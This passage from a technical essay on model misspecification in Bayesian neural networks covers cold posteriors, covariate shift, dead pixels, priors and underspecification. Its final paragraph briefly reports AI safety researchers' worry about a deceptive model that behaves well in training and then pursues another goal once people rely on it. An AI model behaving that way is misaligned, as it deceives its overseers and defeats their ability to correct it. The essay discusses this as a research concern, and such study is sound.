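Averaged over the test inputs, de-amplification can at most cancel the estimation bias. If it did more, the fitted model would have a smaller test error than f̄, which is by definition the best in the class. (A posterior predictive can escape this limit, because an average of several models may lie outside the class.)

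For an ordinary linear model, the last part is always zero, because the errors of the best line are uncorrelated with every linear function of x, and the difference between two lines is also linear. In the example where the learner measures only at −4 and 4, the test error of 34.1 is therefore 5.7 from misspecification plus 28.4 from estimation.

### The R-IDeA method

Tang and colleagues use this decomposition to design a learner called R-IDeA, which selects inputs that are representative, informative and de-amplifying. It scores each candidate input by multiplying three factors, including the expected information gain and a factor that is higher if adding the input makes the chosen inputs more like the test inputs. A setting λ controls how much this similarity factor counts.

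The remaining factor favours inputs where the misspecification error and the current estimation error have the same sign, because a measurement there can correct an estimation error that adds to the misspecification error. Neither error is known, so the learner trains a second model that fits the data but is penalised for staying within a threshold τ of the fitted model. The learner then favours inputs where the two models differ by more than τ.

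Tang and colleagues present a proof that a large enough gap between the fitted model and the best one guarantees matching signs. The proof cannot be right, because the size of a gap doesn't determine its direction. If the best model is 1 unit too high and the fitted model is 10 units below it, the gap is large but the signs differ. A measurement there would still be useful, because the fitted model is off by 9 units. The factor may therefore work by finding large estimation errors of either sign.

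They compared R-IDeA with random sampling, standard adaptive design and a version without the last factor, called R-I. One experiment fitted a straight line to the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² from above, with 10 measurements and 20 runs. R-IDeA had the lowest error, followed by R-I, and both did better than random sampling. Since the amplification part is zero for a linear model, this gain must come from a smaller estimation bias. With a quadratic model, which can represent the true curve, all the methods ended with similar errors. Adding a cubic term to the curve made the straight line a worse approximation and reduced but did not remove R-IDeA's advantage over random sampling.

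In another experiment, the learner took 30 measurements to locate two signal sources. Its model assumed a source strength of 1 and a background level of 0.1, but both were actually 0.4. In a third, the learner chose when to take 10 blood samples in the 24 hours after a drug dose. Its model assumed that the body absorbs 60% of the drug quickly and the rest at a quarter of that rate, but the simulated body absorbed all of it at a single rate. R-IDeA had the lowest error in both experiments, even though its inputs resembled the test inputs least. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to the error it causes, although a bound such as Cε² still limits that error.

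These results depend on the settings. In the drug experiment, R-IDeA did worse than random sampling with λ = 0.25, and with λ = 0.5 it beat R-I at only one of the thresholds tested. Tang and colleagues have no automatic way to choose λ and τ, and someone running a real experiment could not compare settings by test error beforehand.

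## Whether neural networks are misspecified

Most of the examples so far used straight lines, which are easy to prove wrong. A large neural network can approximate almost any function, so its model class largely does contain the true average output on training inputs, or something close enough. Misspecification may still explain the network's failures, because a model class also includes assumptions about the noise and the independence of the examples, and it has to cover the inputs the network receives in use.

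### What universal approximation guarantees

Several mathematicians proved the universal approximation theorem in 1989. It shows that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, such as the inputs between 0 and 1, to within any tolerance above zero everywhere in the region. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

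For the curve y = x², four hidden units are enough to stay within 0.008 of the truth between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 0.25 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, x − 0.25) + 0.5 max(0, x − 0.5) + 0.5 max(0, x − 0.75) − 0.008.

Each unit is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so the network's output is made of straight pieces. After the last bend, at x = 0.75, the output continues in a straight line, and at x = 3 the network predicts 4.5 instead of 9.

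Adding a fifth unit, c max(0, x − 1), changes nothing between 0 and 1. With c = 2.25 the network predicts 9 at x = 3, and with c = −2.25 it predicts 0. The larger class therefore contains a network that is right at x = 3, but that network fits training data between 0 and 1 no better than networks with other values of c. Weight decay leads to c = 0, because a nonzero c adds to the penalty without reducing the training error. A Bayesian learner would keep its prior uncertainty about c. If the prior standard deviation is 1, this uncertainty contributes a standard deviation of 2 to the prediction at x = 3, so the true value is a little over two standard deviations away. The straight line in the earlier example missed by at least 37 standard deviations.

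This failure is a case of underspecification, because the model class contains a good solution but the data are not enough to identify it. Universal approximation therefore removes one source of error inside the training range, but outside that range the prediction depends on the prior or the training procedure.

### The prior over functions

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) assumes that models are wrong. Its example is the choice between fitting a straight line, a cubic or a polynomial of degree 10,000 to monthly airline passenger numbers. Wilson and Izmailov think the truth probably lies outside all three classes, but they prefer the largest because it includes the other two and some setting of its coefficients describes reality better than either of them can.

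In their view, how well a model generalises depends largely on its support and its inductive biases. The support is the range of datasets to which the model gives positive probability, and the inductive biases are how it divides that probability among them. A straight-line model has narrow support, so its posterior contracts around a wrong answer. A model with wide support can also learn badly if it spreads its probability too evenly. Their example is a large network with no built-in assumptions about images, compared with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture.

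A prior with wide support does not guarantee generalisation. As an extreme case, suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no features and the output is also yes or no. There are eight possible inputs and 256 possible functions, and the prior gives every function the same probability. After the learner has seen the correct outputs for six inputs, four functions remain, split evenly on each of the other two inputs. The class contains the truth and the posterior is exact, but the learner has learned nothing about the inputs it hasn't seen. Gelada and Buckman, in a blog post critical of Bayesian neural networks, argue that inference cannot give useful uncertainties if the prior does not distinguish functions that generalise from functions that don't.

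The usual prior for a Bayesian neural network is an independent Gaussian for each weight. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues drew weights from this prior for ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers. With a typical draw, the network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image, so the prior does not reflect what anyone believes about photographs.

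In a small model, the data would soon outweigh a bad prior. But *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) notes that the prior can dominate when there are few examples relative to the number of parameters, which is common with neural networks. Much of the literature on Bayesian neural networks calls a bad prior "prior misspecification", although under the narrow definition it is not misspecification if the model class contains the truth.

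### The noise model in network regression

A classifier usually ends with a softmax, a function that turns the network's outputs into a probability for each class. The softmax can produce any set of class probabilities, so a flexible enough classifier can represent almost any relation between inputs and labels. Regression does not automatically have this flexibility, as Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021). Training with squared error assumes Gaussian noise of constant size, and making the network larger does not relax this assumption.

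They compared three noise models on simulated data with two likely outcomes at each input. A Gaussian with a fixed variance recovered only the average of the outcomes. A Gaussian whose variance could depend on the input also recovered their overall spread. Only a normalising flow, which learns to reshape a simple distribution into almost any other, reproduced the two peaks.

In the earlier example of a car at a fork, suppose that the correct steering angles are −1 and 1, equally common and each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 is centred on zero, and its KL divergence from the truth is 49 nats. If the variance is fitted too, the divergence falls to 1.6 nats, but the wider Gaussian still puts only 29% of its probability within 0.3 of a correct angle, where nearly all the data lie.

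Cervera and colleagues also trained a Bayesian network with the fixed-variance model. Its uncertainty about the weights had almost no effect on predictions within the training range, because the network had learned the average correctly. As in the earlier example of a single Gaussian fitted to two groups, the posterior concentrated on the closest parameter and did not reflect the error in the noise model.

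In another experiment, the network predicted two outputs at once. Squared error treats their noise as independent, but the data formed two clusters in which the outputs were dependent. Cervera and colleagues arranged the clusters so that each output looked Gaussian on its own, so plotting the outputs separately would not have revealed the problem.

Their steering data came from a short recording of human driving. Successive frames of a video are nearly the same picture, so the examples were not independent either. Treating them as independent makes the posterior too narrow, as in the earlier example of ten readings a day.

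These experiments show that a large network can be misspecified, but mostly on inputs like those it was trained on. A better noise model did not solve the problem outside the training range, where even the normalising flow's uncertainty was arbitrary because the training loss depends only on predictions at the training inputs.

### Grünwald and van Ommen's failure in neural networks

A wrong noise model can also make the predicted average inaccurate, as it did in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments with polynomials. *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, by De Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen, shows the same overfitting with sums of waves.

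According to the review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), Bayesian neural networks show a similar inconsistency, which disappears under variational inference. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, often one with an independent Gaussian for each weight.

Variational inference is cruder than the calculation it outperforms. It plausibly does better because the failure depends on mixing many bad models, and an approximation that stays close to one setting of the weights does less of this mixing. If so, variational inference avoids the failure by accident, and the noise model is still wrong.

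Classifiers may be less prone to this failure, because it requires a non-convex model class. The average of two sets of class probabilities is another set of class probabilities, so a very flexible softmax classifier has a nearly convex class. In *Addressing the Inconsistency in Bayesian Deep Learning via Generalized Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) also suggest that convexity may protect large networks, but they mean convexity of the loss in the weights. That does not establish the protection, because the loss can be convex in the weights when the class of distributions is not convex, as in linear regression with Gaussian noise.

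Experiments on Bayesian neural networks are also hard to interpret because the approximations they use may not behave much like exact Bayesian inference. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?* (Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, 2025) tested several popular approximations, including variational inference, and found that they lost information from earlier data when new data arrived in stages, and that their predictions broke coherence rules that exact Bayesian predictions obey.

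### The cold posterior effect

The best-known evidence that something is wrong with Bayesian neural networks comes from Wenzel and colleagues. They raised the whole posterior to a power, written as 1/T:

[p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T).

The temperature T is 1 for the ordinary posterior and below 1 for a cold posterior. With T = 1/10, the learning rate is 10, so every training example counts ten times, and a Gaussian prior's variance falls to a tenth of its original value.

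If the model and prior are correct, a temperature of T = 1 should in theory give the best predictions. Wenzel and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They sampled networks from the posterior by adding noise during training, and averaged the predictions of 27 of them. At T = 1 this average did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. It did considerably better at temperatures below 1/10, and still beat the single network at T = 1/10,000. A different network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2.

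"How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?" (2020) reported that no published Bayesian network was known to perform well at a temperature of T = 1. Many earlier papers had used lower temperatures, in at least two cases because of an accident in the code.

Wenzel and colleagues first looked for an error in their sampling. They generated data from small networks whose weights came from the prior, so the model was correct by construction. Here T = 1 was best, as one would expect if misspecification caused the effect on real data. Their sampler also agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that they treat as the gold standard. However, these networks had at most three layers of ten units, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the sampler was accurate for ResNet-20. The sampler did pass other checks on the large networks.

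### Label noise and data augmentation

Laurence Aitchison's 2021 explanation starts from how people build datasets. Suppose that three people label each photograph, and the dataset keeps only the photographs on which all three agree. For one blurred picture, each person independently says "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with probability 0.2. All three say "cat" with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, and all three say "dog" with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. The correct likelihood for a label in the dataset is therefore the cube of the probability that one person would give it, which is equivalent to a learning rate of 3.

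The ordinary likelihood overstates the noise in such labels. When the three people agree about this picture, they say "cat" 98% of the time, not 80%. Chen and colleagues also describe cold posteriors as a correction for priors that imply more label noise than carefully selected datasets contain. In 2022, Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues likewise attributed the effect to misstated label noise.

*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) shows that in regression, raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, gives exactly the same posterior as changing the model's noise variance from σ² to Tσ². If a modeller assumes ten times the real noise variance, raising the likelihood to the power 10 (a learning rate of 10) therefore gives the right posterior over the parameters.

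Taken literally, Aitchison's mechanism requires ten labellers per photograph to justify a learning rate of 10 and a hundred to justify a learning rate of 100, so it may explain only part of the effect at very low temperatures.

Data augmentation is another possible cause of the cold posterior effect. Engineers often train image classifiers on flipped or shifted copies of each picture, as Wenzel and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. The copies carry some additional information, but the ordinary likelihood has no clear rule for counting them. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) review the evidence in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that augmentation was largely responsible for the effect in their experiments. A year later, Seth Nabarro and colleagues found that the effect could persist even when they treated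 augmentation in a properly Bayesian way. It also appeared in Wenzel and colleagues' film-review network, which used an ordinary likelihood without augmentation.

### The prior and underfitting

The usual prior might also be the cause, since it favours implausible functions. Wenzel and colleagues tried Gaussian priors with several variances, and a temperature below 1 was best with all of them. The best temperature was also lower for wider and deeper networks, where a bad prior should matter more. They concluded that the prior was probably involved but that simply rescaling it would not fix it. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues later weakened the effect with heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights.

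*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that misspecification, whether in the prior, the likelihood or both, produces a cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning roughly that it fits even the training data less closely than it should. A misspecified model whose posterior does not underfit shows no such effect, so the absence of the effect is no evidence that a model is correct.

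According to the same work, cold posteriors are ordinary posteriors for other combinations of likelihood and prior. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected a simpler claim of this kind by Wilson and Izmailov. In the photograph example, the cubed probabilities of "cat" and "dog" add up to 0.52, so they are not a complete set of probabilities for the label. The remaining 0.48 can be assigned to a third outcome, in which the labellers disagree and the photograph is left out. Whether a cold posterior has a sensible Bayesian interpretation therefore depends on whether such an outcome corresponds to anything in how the data were collected.

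### A cold posterior effect with a correct model

The approximation alone can also cause the effect. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with a correct likelihood and prior. It uses mean-field variational inference, which gives every parameter its own independent Gaussian.

In their most extreme example, each training input has P equal coordinates, so the data determine the sum of the P coefficients but not the individual ones. An exact posterior represents this through strong correlations between the coefficients, which the mean-field approximation omits.

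Suppose each coefficient has a prior variance of 1, and the data reduce the variance of a prediction at an input of length 1 in the training direction to 1/101. At inputs at right angles to the training direction, the exact variance stays at 1. The mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 100/P) in every direction. A temperature of T multiplies it by T, so one can calculate which temperature restores the exact answer:

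| Number of coefficients | Exact variance in the training direction | Mean-field variance | Correct T in the training direction | Correct T at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 0.50 | 51 |
| 1,024 | 0.0099 | 0.911 | 0.011 | 1.1 |

With 1,024 coefficients, the approximation learns almost nothing from the data about inputs like those in training. A temperature of about 0.01 fixes its predictions on those inputs, even though the model is correctly specified.

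Odgers and colleagues prove that, if the prior has the same variance in every direction, the mean-field approximation's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never lower than the exact posterior's. They also trained two neural networks on points from a sine curve. In the region with data, the network with 512 units per layer gave less certain predictions than the one with 16, as this account predicts, but they regard the result as preliminary.

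Their explanation does not directly cover the original experiments, since Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posterior instead of using a mean-field approximation. But it does mean that a cold posterior effect alone does not show that a network is misspecified.

### Where the dispute stands

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin tested the prior and the approximation together in November 2026. They trained image classifiers without data augmentation on CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They combined seven approximate methods with four families of priors, including heavy-tailed ones, and lowered the temperature from 1 to one ten-millionth.

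The results depended heavily on the choice of method and hardly at all on the choice of prior. Both mean-field methods showed a strong cold posterior effect and had the lowest accuracy even at their best temperatures. Methods that train several networks together and push them to differ depended much less on temperature, and they often matched or beat ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues caution that they tested only simple priors with fixed settings. Their result doesn't contradict Fortuin's success with heavy-tailed priors, which relied on a sampling method that needs more computation.

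*Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect outside image and text classification, in Bayesian deep Q-learning, where a network learns by trial and error how valuable each action is. Agents with lower temperatures scored higher on average over 50 runs on a set of simple video games. The exact posterior can also predict less well than an approximation in much simpler models. *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, reports linear regressions in which variational inference predicted better than the exact posterior.

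No single explanation covers all of these results. Curated labels, augmentation, priors and approximations can each produce or strengthen the effect, and how much each contributes seems to vary between experiments. Some of these are forms of misspecification, but approximation is not, and it mattered more than the choice among simple priors in the 2026 experiments.

### Learning rates above and below 1

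Statisticians correcting for a misspecified model usually choose a learning rate below 1, such as the value of about 0.4 that SafeBayes selected in the experiments described earlier. Cold posteriors use rates above 1, often far above. The two literatures are easy to confuse because Chen and colleagues write T for the learning rate, while Wenzel and colleagues write T for its inverse.

The two effects cannot reflect the same kind of error, since one requires less weight on the data and the other requires more. A rate below 1 helps when the data contain less information than the model assumes, for example because the noise is larger or many video frames show the same scene. A rate above 1 helps when they contain more, as with labels that several people have checked.

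One network can have both kinds of error. Suppose that every scene in a driving dataset appears in five identical frames, and that three people had to agree on the label of each scene. Correcting for the repeated frames requires a rate of 1/5, and correcting for the agreed labels requires a rate of 3, so the right rate is 0.6. Tuning the rate on held-out data reveals only the combined value, so a best rate near 1 could come from a correct model or from two large errors that cancel.

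### Predictions outside the training distribution

Almost all of the evidence on the cold posterior effect concerns accuracy on ordinary test sets, which come from the same source as the training data. It therefore does not establish that misspecification causes failures outside the training distribution, and the best temperature for familiar inputs may be a bad choice for unfamiliar ones.

In the five-measurement example from the first section, lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/10 leaves the fitted line unchanged. The predictive standard deviation falls only from 1.09 to 1.01 at x = 0, in the middle of the data, but it falls by more than half, from 3.3 to 1.4, at x = 10, far from the data. Testing only on inputs similar to the training data would therefore barely reveal the change.

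Odgers and colleagues compared mean-field predictions with exact ones on real regression datasets, using a model whose exact posterior they could calculate. On familiar test data, temperatures below 1 brought the two closest together. On out-of-distribution data, the best temperature was always higher than on familiar data, and often above 1. Because they compared the predictions with those of the exact posterior rather than with the true outputs, these results concern the quality of the approximation. If the model is wrong on the new inputs, matching its exact posterior reproduces that error.

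Chen and colleagues found a similar conflict in classifiers. They trained one network on handwritten digits and showed it Japanese characters, and trained another on CIFAR-10 and showed it photographs of house numbers. Higher learning rates improved accuracy on familiar images, but lower rates made the networks appropriately less certain about unfamiliar ones. Because none of the available labels was correct for the new images, the experiment tests whether a network detects unfamiliar inputs, not whether it predicts well after a covariate shift, where a correct label still exists.

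After such a shift, the cold posterior that scores best on a curated test set could be overconfident. In the photograph example, a classifier that fits the curated dataset well gives the label "cat" a probability of 98% for the blurred picture. In use, nobody removes the pictures on which people disagree, and a single person would call this one "cat" only 80% of the time.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging Under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov et al. (2021) found that Bayesian averaging can be less accurate than ordinary training under covariate shift. They trace this to directions in which the training inputs do not vary, so the posterior does not contract along them.

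## Failures under shift when the model contains a good solution

The main example from Izmailov et al. is a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. On ordinary test photographs, the average over its posterior was more than five percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate. On heavily pixelated copies, the average was right 44% of the time and the MAP estimate 69%. Both used the same architecture and the same kind of training images, so some setting of the weights classifies pixelated photographs fairly well, and the limits of the model class cannot explain the gap.

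A crude approximation of the posterior is not an obvious cause either, since the researchers sampled it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. Izmailov et al. repeated the comparison with smaller networks and added deep ensembles, each of which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with added fog or altered brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. An explanation also has to account for why the Bayesian networks did about as well as the others when the digits were only rotated, shifted or rescaled.

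### Dead pixels

Some pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black (zero) in every training example. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights on these pixels only multiply zero during training, so they don't affect the predictions or the likelihood. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior equals their prior.

The MAP estimate sets the weight on a dead pixel to zero, where the prior density is highest, so the unit's input doesn't change if the pixel lights up. In a network drawn from the posterior, the weight is random, so a lit pixel adds noise to the input. Suppose there are 100 dead pixels, the prior standard deviation is 0.1 and corruption raises all of the pixels to 1. The noise in each unit's input then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1.

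In Bayesian linear regression with a prior centred on zero, averaging over models cancels this noise, and only the uncertainty grows. The noise need not cancel when the learner averages many neural networks, because a neural network is not linear in its weights. Take a single unit with output max(0, x + vz), where x is the useful signal, z is a dead pixel and v has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With x = 1 and z = 0, the output is 1. If z rises to 3, the MAP output is still 1, but the average over v is 1.76, because the unit replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. More training images with black borders would not change this, since they carry no information about v.

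### Linear dependencies between inputs

A dead pixel is the simplest case of a more general problem. Suppose a model predicts y = ax₁ + bx₂ from two thermometers that always agree in training. The data determine a + b, but a − b keeps its prior distribution. If y is twice the temperature, the MAP estimate approaches a = b = 1. If one thermometer then reads 5 degrees too high and the other 5 degrees too low, the MAP prediction stays the same, but the prediction from a posterior draw changes by 5(a − b), which has a standard deviation of about 7 if each coefficient has a prior standard deviation of 1. Other faults do affect the MAP prediction, which is off by 10 if only one thermometer drifts by 10 degrees.

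Izmailov et al. prove a general version for independent Gaussian priors. If some linear combination of the inputs is constant across the training set, the matching combination of first-layer weights has the same distribution under the posterior as under the prior, and it is zero in the MAP estimate. For convolutional networks, the same result applies to linear combinations of the pixels within the small image patches that the filters cover.

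To test this, they added noise to MNIST digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The MAP estimate was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. This also explains why the type of corruption matters. Random noise breaks the dependencies between pixels, whereas moving a digit sideways leaves the statistics of small patches almost unchanged.

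Very small training sets should cause the same problem without any shift, because many combinations of pixels are constant by chance. Fifty MNIST images can vary in at most 49 of 784 possible directions. With 50 training images, the MAP estimate classified 66.4% of ordinary test digits correctly and the Bayesian average 53.4%. With 1,000 images, the difference disappeared.

Cruder approximations can do better than accurate sampling under shift. Izmailov et al. report these accuracies for a fully connected network on MNIST:

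| Method | Clean digits | Gaussian noise | Altered brightness | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

The mean-field method treats the weights as independent, so its approximate posterior usually cannot be narrow in the directions that the data determine and wide in the others. It ends up too narrow in the directions that the data do not determine. The previous section described this as an error in Odgers and colleagues' example with equal coordinates, but here it helps, because the true labels do not depend on those directions.

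### The EmpCov prior

If the problem comes from weights that keep a wide prior, a narrower prior on those weights should reduce it. Izmailov et al. designed the EmpCov prior for this purpose. It gives the first-layer weights a Gaussian distribution with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs have variance s², the prior variance of the weights is αs² + ε. For a dead pixel, s² is zero, so the prior variance is ε. With ε = 0.0001, the noise from the 100 lit pixels above would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.

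For a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10 it made the Bayesian network competitive with deep ensembles. It helped little on MNIST digits with fog or altered brightness, which raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights, so Izmailov et al. designed a second prior that keeps this sum near zero. That prior greatly improved the results for fog and brightness, but not for Gaussian noise. Neither prior works for every kind of shift, and the EmpCov network still did worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

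Priors with heavier tails did not close the gap to the MAP estimate either. In the experiments on the cold posterior effect described in the previous section, Cheng and colleagues found that the choice among simple families of priors made little difference. But all four families treat the weights as independent, and none singles out directions in which the inputs barely vary, so a prior that does single them out could still help a lot.

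### Whether a bad prior is a form of misspecification

Izmailov et al. distinguish their result from earlier work on misspecification, in which the model class contains no reasonable solution and the posterior contracts around a bad one. Their model class does contain a reasonable solution, since the MAP estimate is robust, and the harm comes from a lack of posterior contraction.

One can reply that the prior is part of a Bayesian model, and that the original prior was a poor specification because results improved when the EmpCov experiments changed only the prior. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the original prior assigns a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ to all 100 dead-pixel weights into one unit lying within 0.01 of zero. This is an odd belief, because anyone who held it would be practically certain that light in the blank border affects which digit the image shows. If the real relation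 were a random draw from this prior, the posterior average would have the best expected log score, and ignoring the border would be a mistake.

The reply is right about the prior, but calling this misspecification hides a practical difference. A learner that fits a line to a curve needs a larger model class, but a larger class would not help with dead pixels because it would still contain the unconstrained weights. The narrow sense of misspecification, in which the class leaves out the truth, is more useful here because it separates these two failures, which have different predictions and remedies.

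The evidence that the class contains a good solution is also limited. The MAP network still got 31% of the pixelated photographs wrong, so it is a reasonable solution but not the true one. Its robustness also depends partly on common training choices. Without weight decay, a dead-pixel weight keeps its starting value, which engineers usually set close to zero. When Izmailov et al. trained networks from larger starting weights without weight decay, the networks' accuracy fell under most corruptions.

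### Spurious features

Dead pixels are a case of underspecification. Underspecification also commonly comes from spurious features, which predict the label in training but not in deployment.

Izmailov et al. tested this with a version of MNIST in which ten added pixels reveal the label of every training image. The test images lack this signal. A network might represent any of three classifiers. The first uses only the shape of the digit, the second uses only the ten pixels, and the third uses the pixels when they are informative and the shape otherwise. The third does well on both the training and test images. But it makes the same predictions as the second on every training image, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between these two at their prior value, however many training images there are.

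The data favour the pixel reader over the shape reader, because some digits are hard to read while the pixels always indicate the correct label. If the shape reader has an average log loss of 0.03 per image and the pixel reader has zero, then after 60,000 images the pixel reader's likelihood is e¹⁸⁰⁰ times higher. No sensible prior could outweigh that difference. A prior can still favour the third classifier over the pixel reader, but only if the modeller already suspects that the pixels may stop being informative.

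On the test images, the methods had these accuracies:

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Bayesian, ordinary Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Bayesian, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

Bayesian averaging does better than the MAP estimate here, although it did worse with noise. The ensemble of convolutional networks was 24 points more accurate than a single MAP network. Such a gain is possible only if separately trained networks make different errors, which D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for as a sign of underspecification.

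The EmpCov prior did not help because the ten pixels vary a lot in training, so the prior allows them large weights. Izmailov et al. describe a similar difficulty with digits written on patterned wallpaper, where the wallpaper might account for most of the variation. The prior assumes that directions with little variation do not matter. This is a good assumption about random noise in images, but it does not protect against a prominent, irrelevant feature.

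### What determines uncertainty far from the data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that a Bayesian learner's uncertainty is not guaranteed to warn that it may predict badly on unfamiliar inputs, even when its model is correctly specified. They imagine a class with only two functions, which differ at every input. Observations from a small region soon show which function is right, and the learner then becomes certain everywhere, including far from the data.

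Most of their analysis uses Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Very wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes whose kernel depends on the architecture and the prior over the weights, so one can compute the networks' posterior uncertainty exactly.

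Suppose we take one noiseless measurement, at x = 1. If the prior covers only lines through the origin, this measurement determines the slope, so the uncertainty is zero at every x. If the prior is instead a Gaussian process with the common kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the posterior variance at distance r from the measurement is 1 − exp(−r²). This is 0 at the measurement, 0.63 one unit away and almost 1 three units away. The measurement is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

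For the second kernel, D'Angelo and Henning show that the uncertainty is roughly a constant minus an estimate of how common such inputs are in training, at least in low dimensions. The kernels of ordinary ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, x), lack this property. Small networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved much like the infinitely wide ones. In a test with MNIST digits, the highest uncertainty for a familiar digit was well above the lowest uncertainty for a picture of clothing. This compares two extreme cases, so it shows that unfamiliar inputs can get lower uncertainty than familiar ones, but not how often they do.

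A prior that generalises well may also make a model's uncertainty a worse warning of error. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a periodic function using two priors. The one that favours periodic functions gave about half the squared error on test data (0.014 against 0.029). It also gave confident predictions far beyond the training inputs, where predictions under the other prior became uncertain. This confidence is justified if the function continues to repeat, but the training data cannot confirm that it does. In their view, any prediction beyond the training inputs relies on prior knowledge, of which the priors of Izmailov et al. are an example.

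*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a prior that depends on both the training inputs and the new input. Since shifted inputs are usually unavailable during training, the method imitates shifts by drawing different subsets of the training data. This can prepare a model for a new mix of familiar inputs, but not for a dead pixel lighting up, because that pixel is black in every subset.

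### Redundant weights in large networks

A modern network has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many directions in weight space hardly affect its training predictions. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) approximate the posterior near a good setting of the weights by a Gaussian and find that its variance in these flat directions equals the prior variance, τ². They call this prior conformity, and it extends the result about dead pixels to other layers. They also drew millions of samples from small networks and found that the distributions of individual weights looked more like the prior as the networks grew. But the weights remained correlated with one another, so the posterior still differed from the prior.

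Whether a flat direction does harm depends on the new input. Let the vector g describe how strongly the prediction at that input responds to each weight, and let g₀ be the part of g in the flat directions. Under the same approximation, these directions add τ²|g₀|² to the prediction's variance. For example, the fifth unit in the previous section's network for y = x² did not affect predictions at the training inputs but made the prediction at x = 3 uncertain.

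Other flat directions are harmless everywhere. For example, if two hidden units both compute max(0, x), the network's output depends only on the sum of their output weights, so dividing that sum differently between them changes no prediction at any input. A wide posterior over weights is therefore a sign of trouble only if the corresponding functions differ on the inputs of interest. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that this kind of uncertainty about weights can remain even with unlimited data, while uncertainty about predictions vanishes. The result covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes that the inputs fill a region with nonzero volume, which is false when the data contain dead pixels or linear dependencies. Rügamer deliberately leaves out distribution shift.

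In larger networks, solutions that fit the training data equally well may make different predictions even on familiar kinds of input. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) restricted the inner weights of a two-layer network to a finite list of settings, which let them calculate the posterior predictive exactly. In one experiment, they built 1,000 settings that fit the training data equally well but made different predictions at new inputs. When they increased the size of the network, the number of input features and the amount of data in proportion, the predictive variance grew instead of shrinking.

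Fisher and Marzouk see this as a drawback of using a more expressive model class to avoid the confident errors of a restrictive one. Their prior puts all its weight on settings they built for the experiment, so the results do not show how an ordinary Gaussian prior would behave, a question they leave to later work.

### Whether a correct model class makes a learner safe

AI safety researchers have disagreed about how much it helps to assume that the model class contains the truth, an assumption they usually call realizability. Some argue that it helps very little, because a wrong hypothesis can match the truth throughout training, and the learner will choose it if the prior favours it. They worry most about a deceptive model, which behaves well in training and pursues some other goal once people rely on it. In that case, training would not find the correct model even though the class contains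 it.

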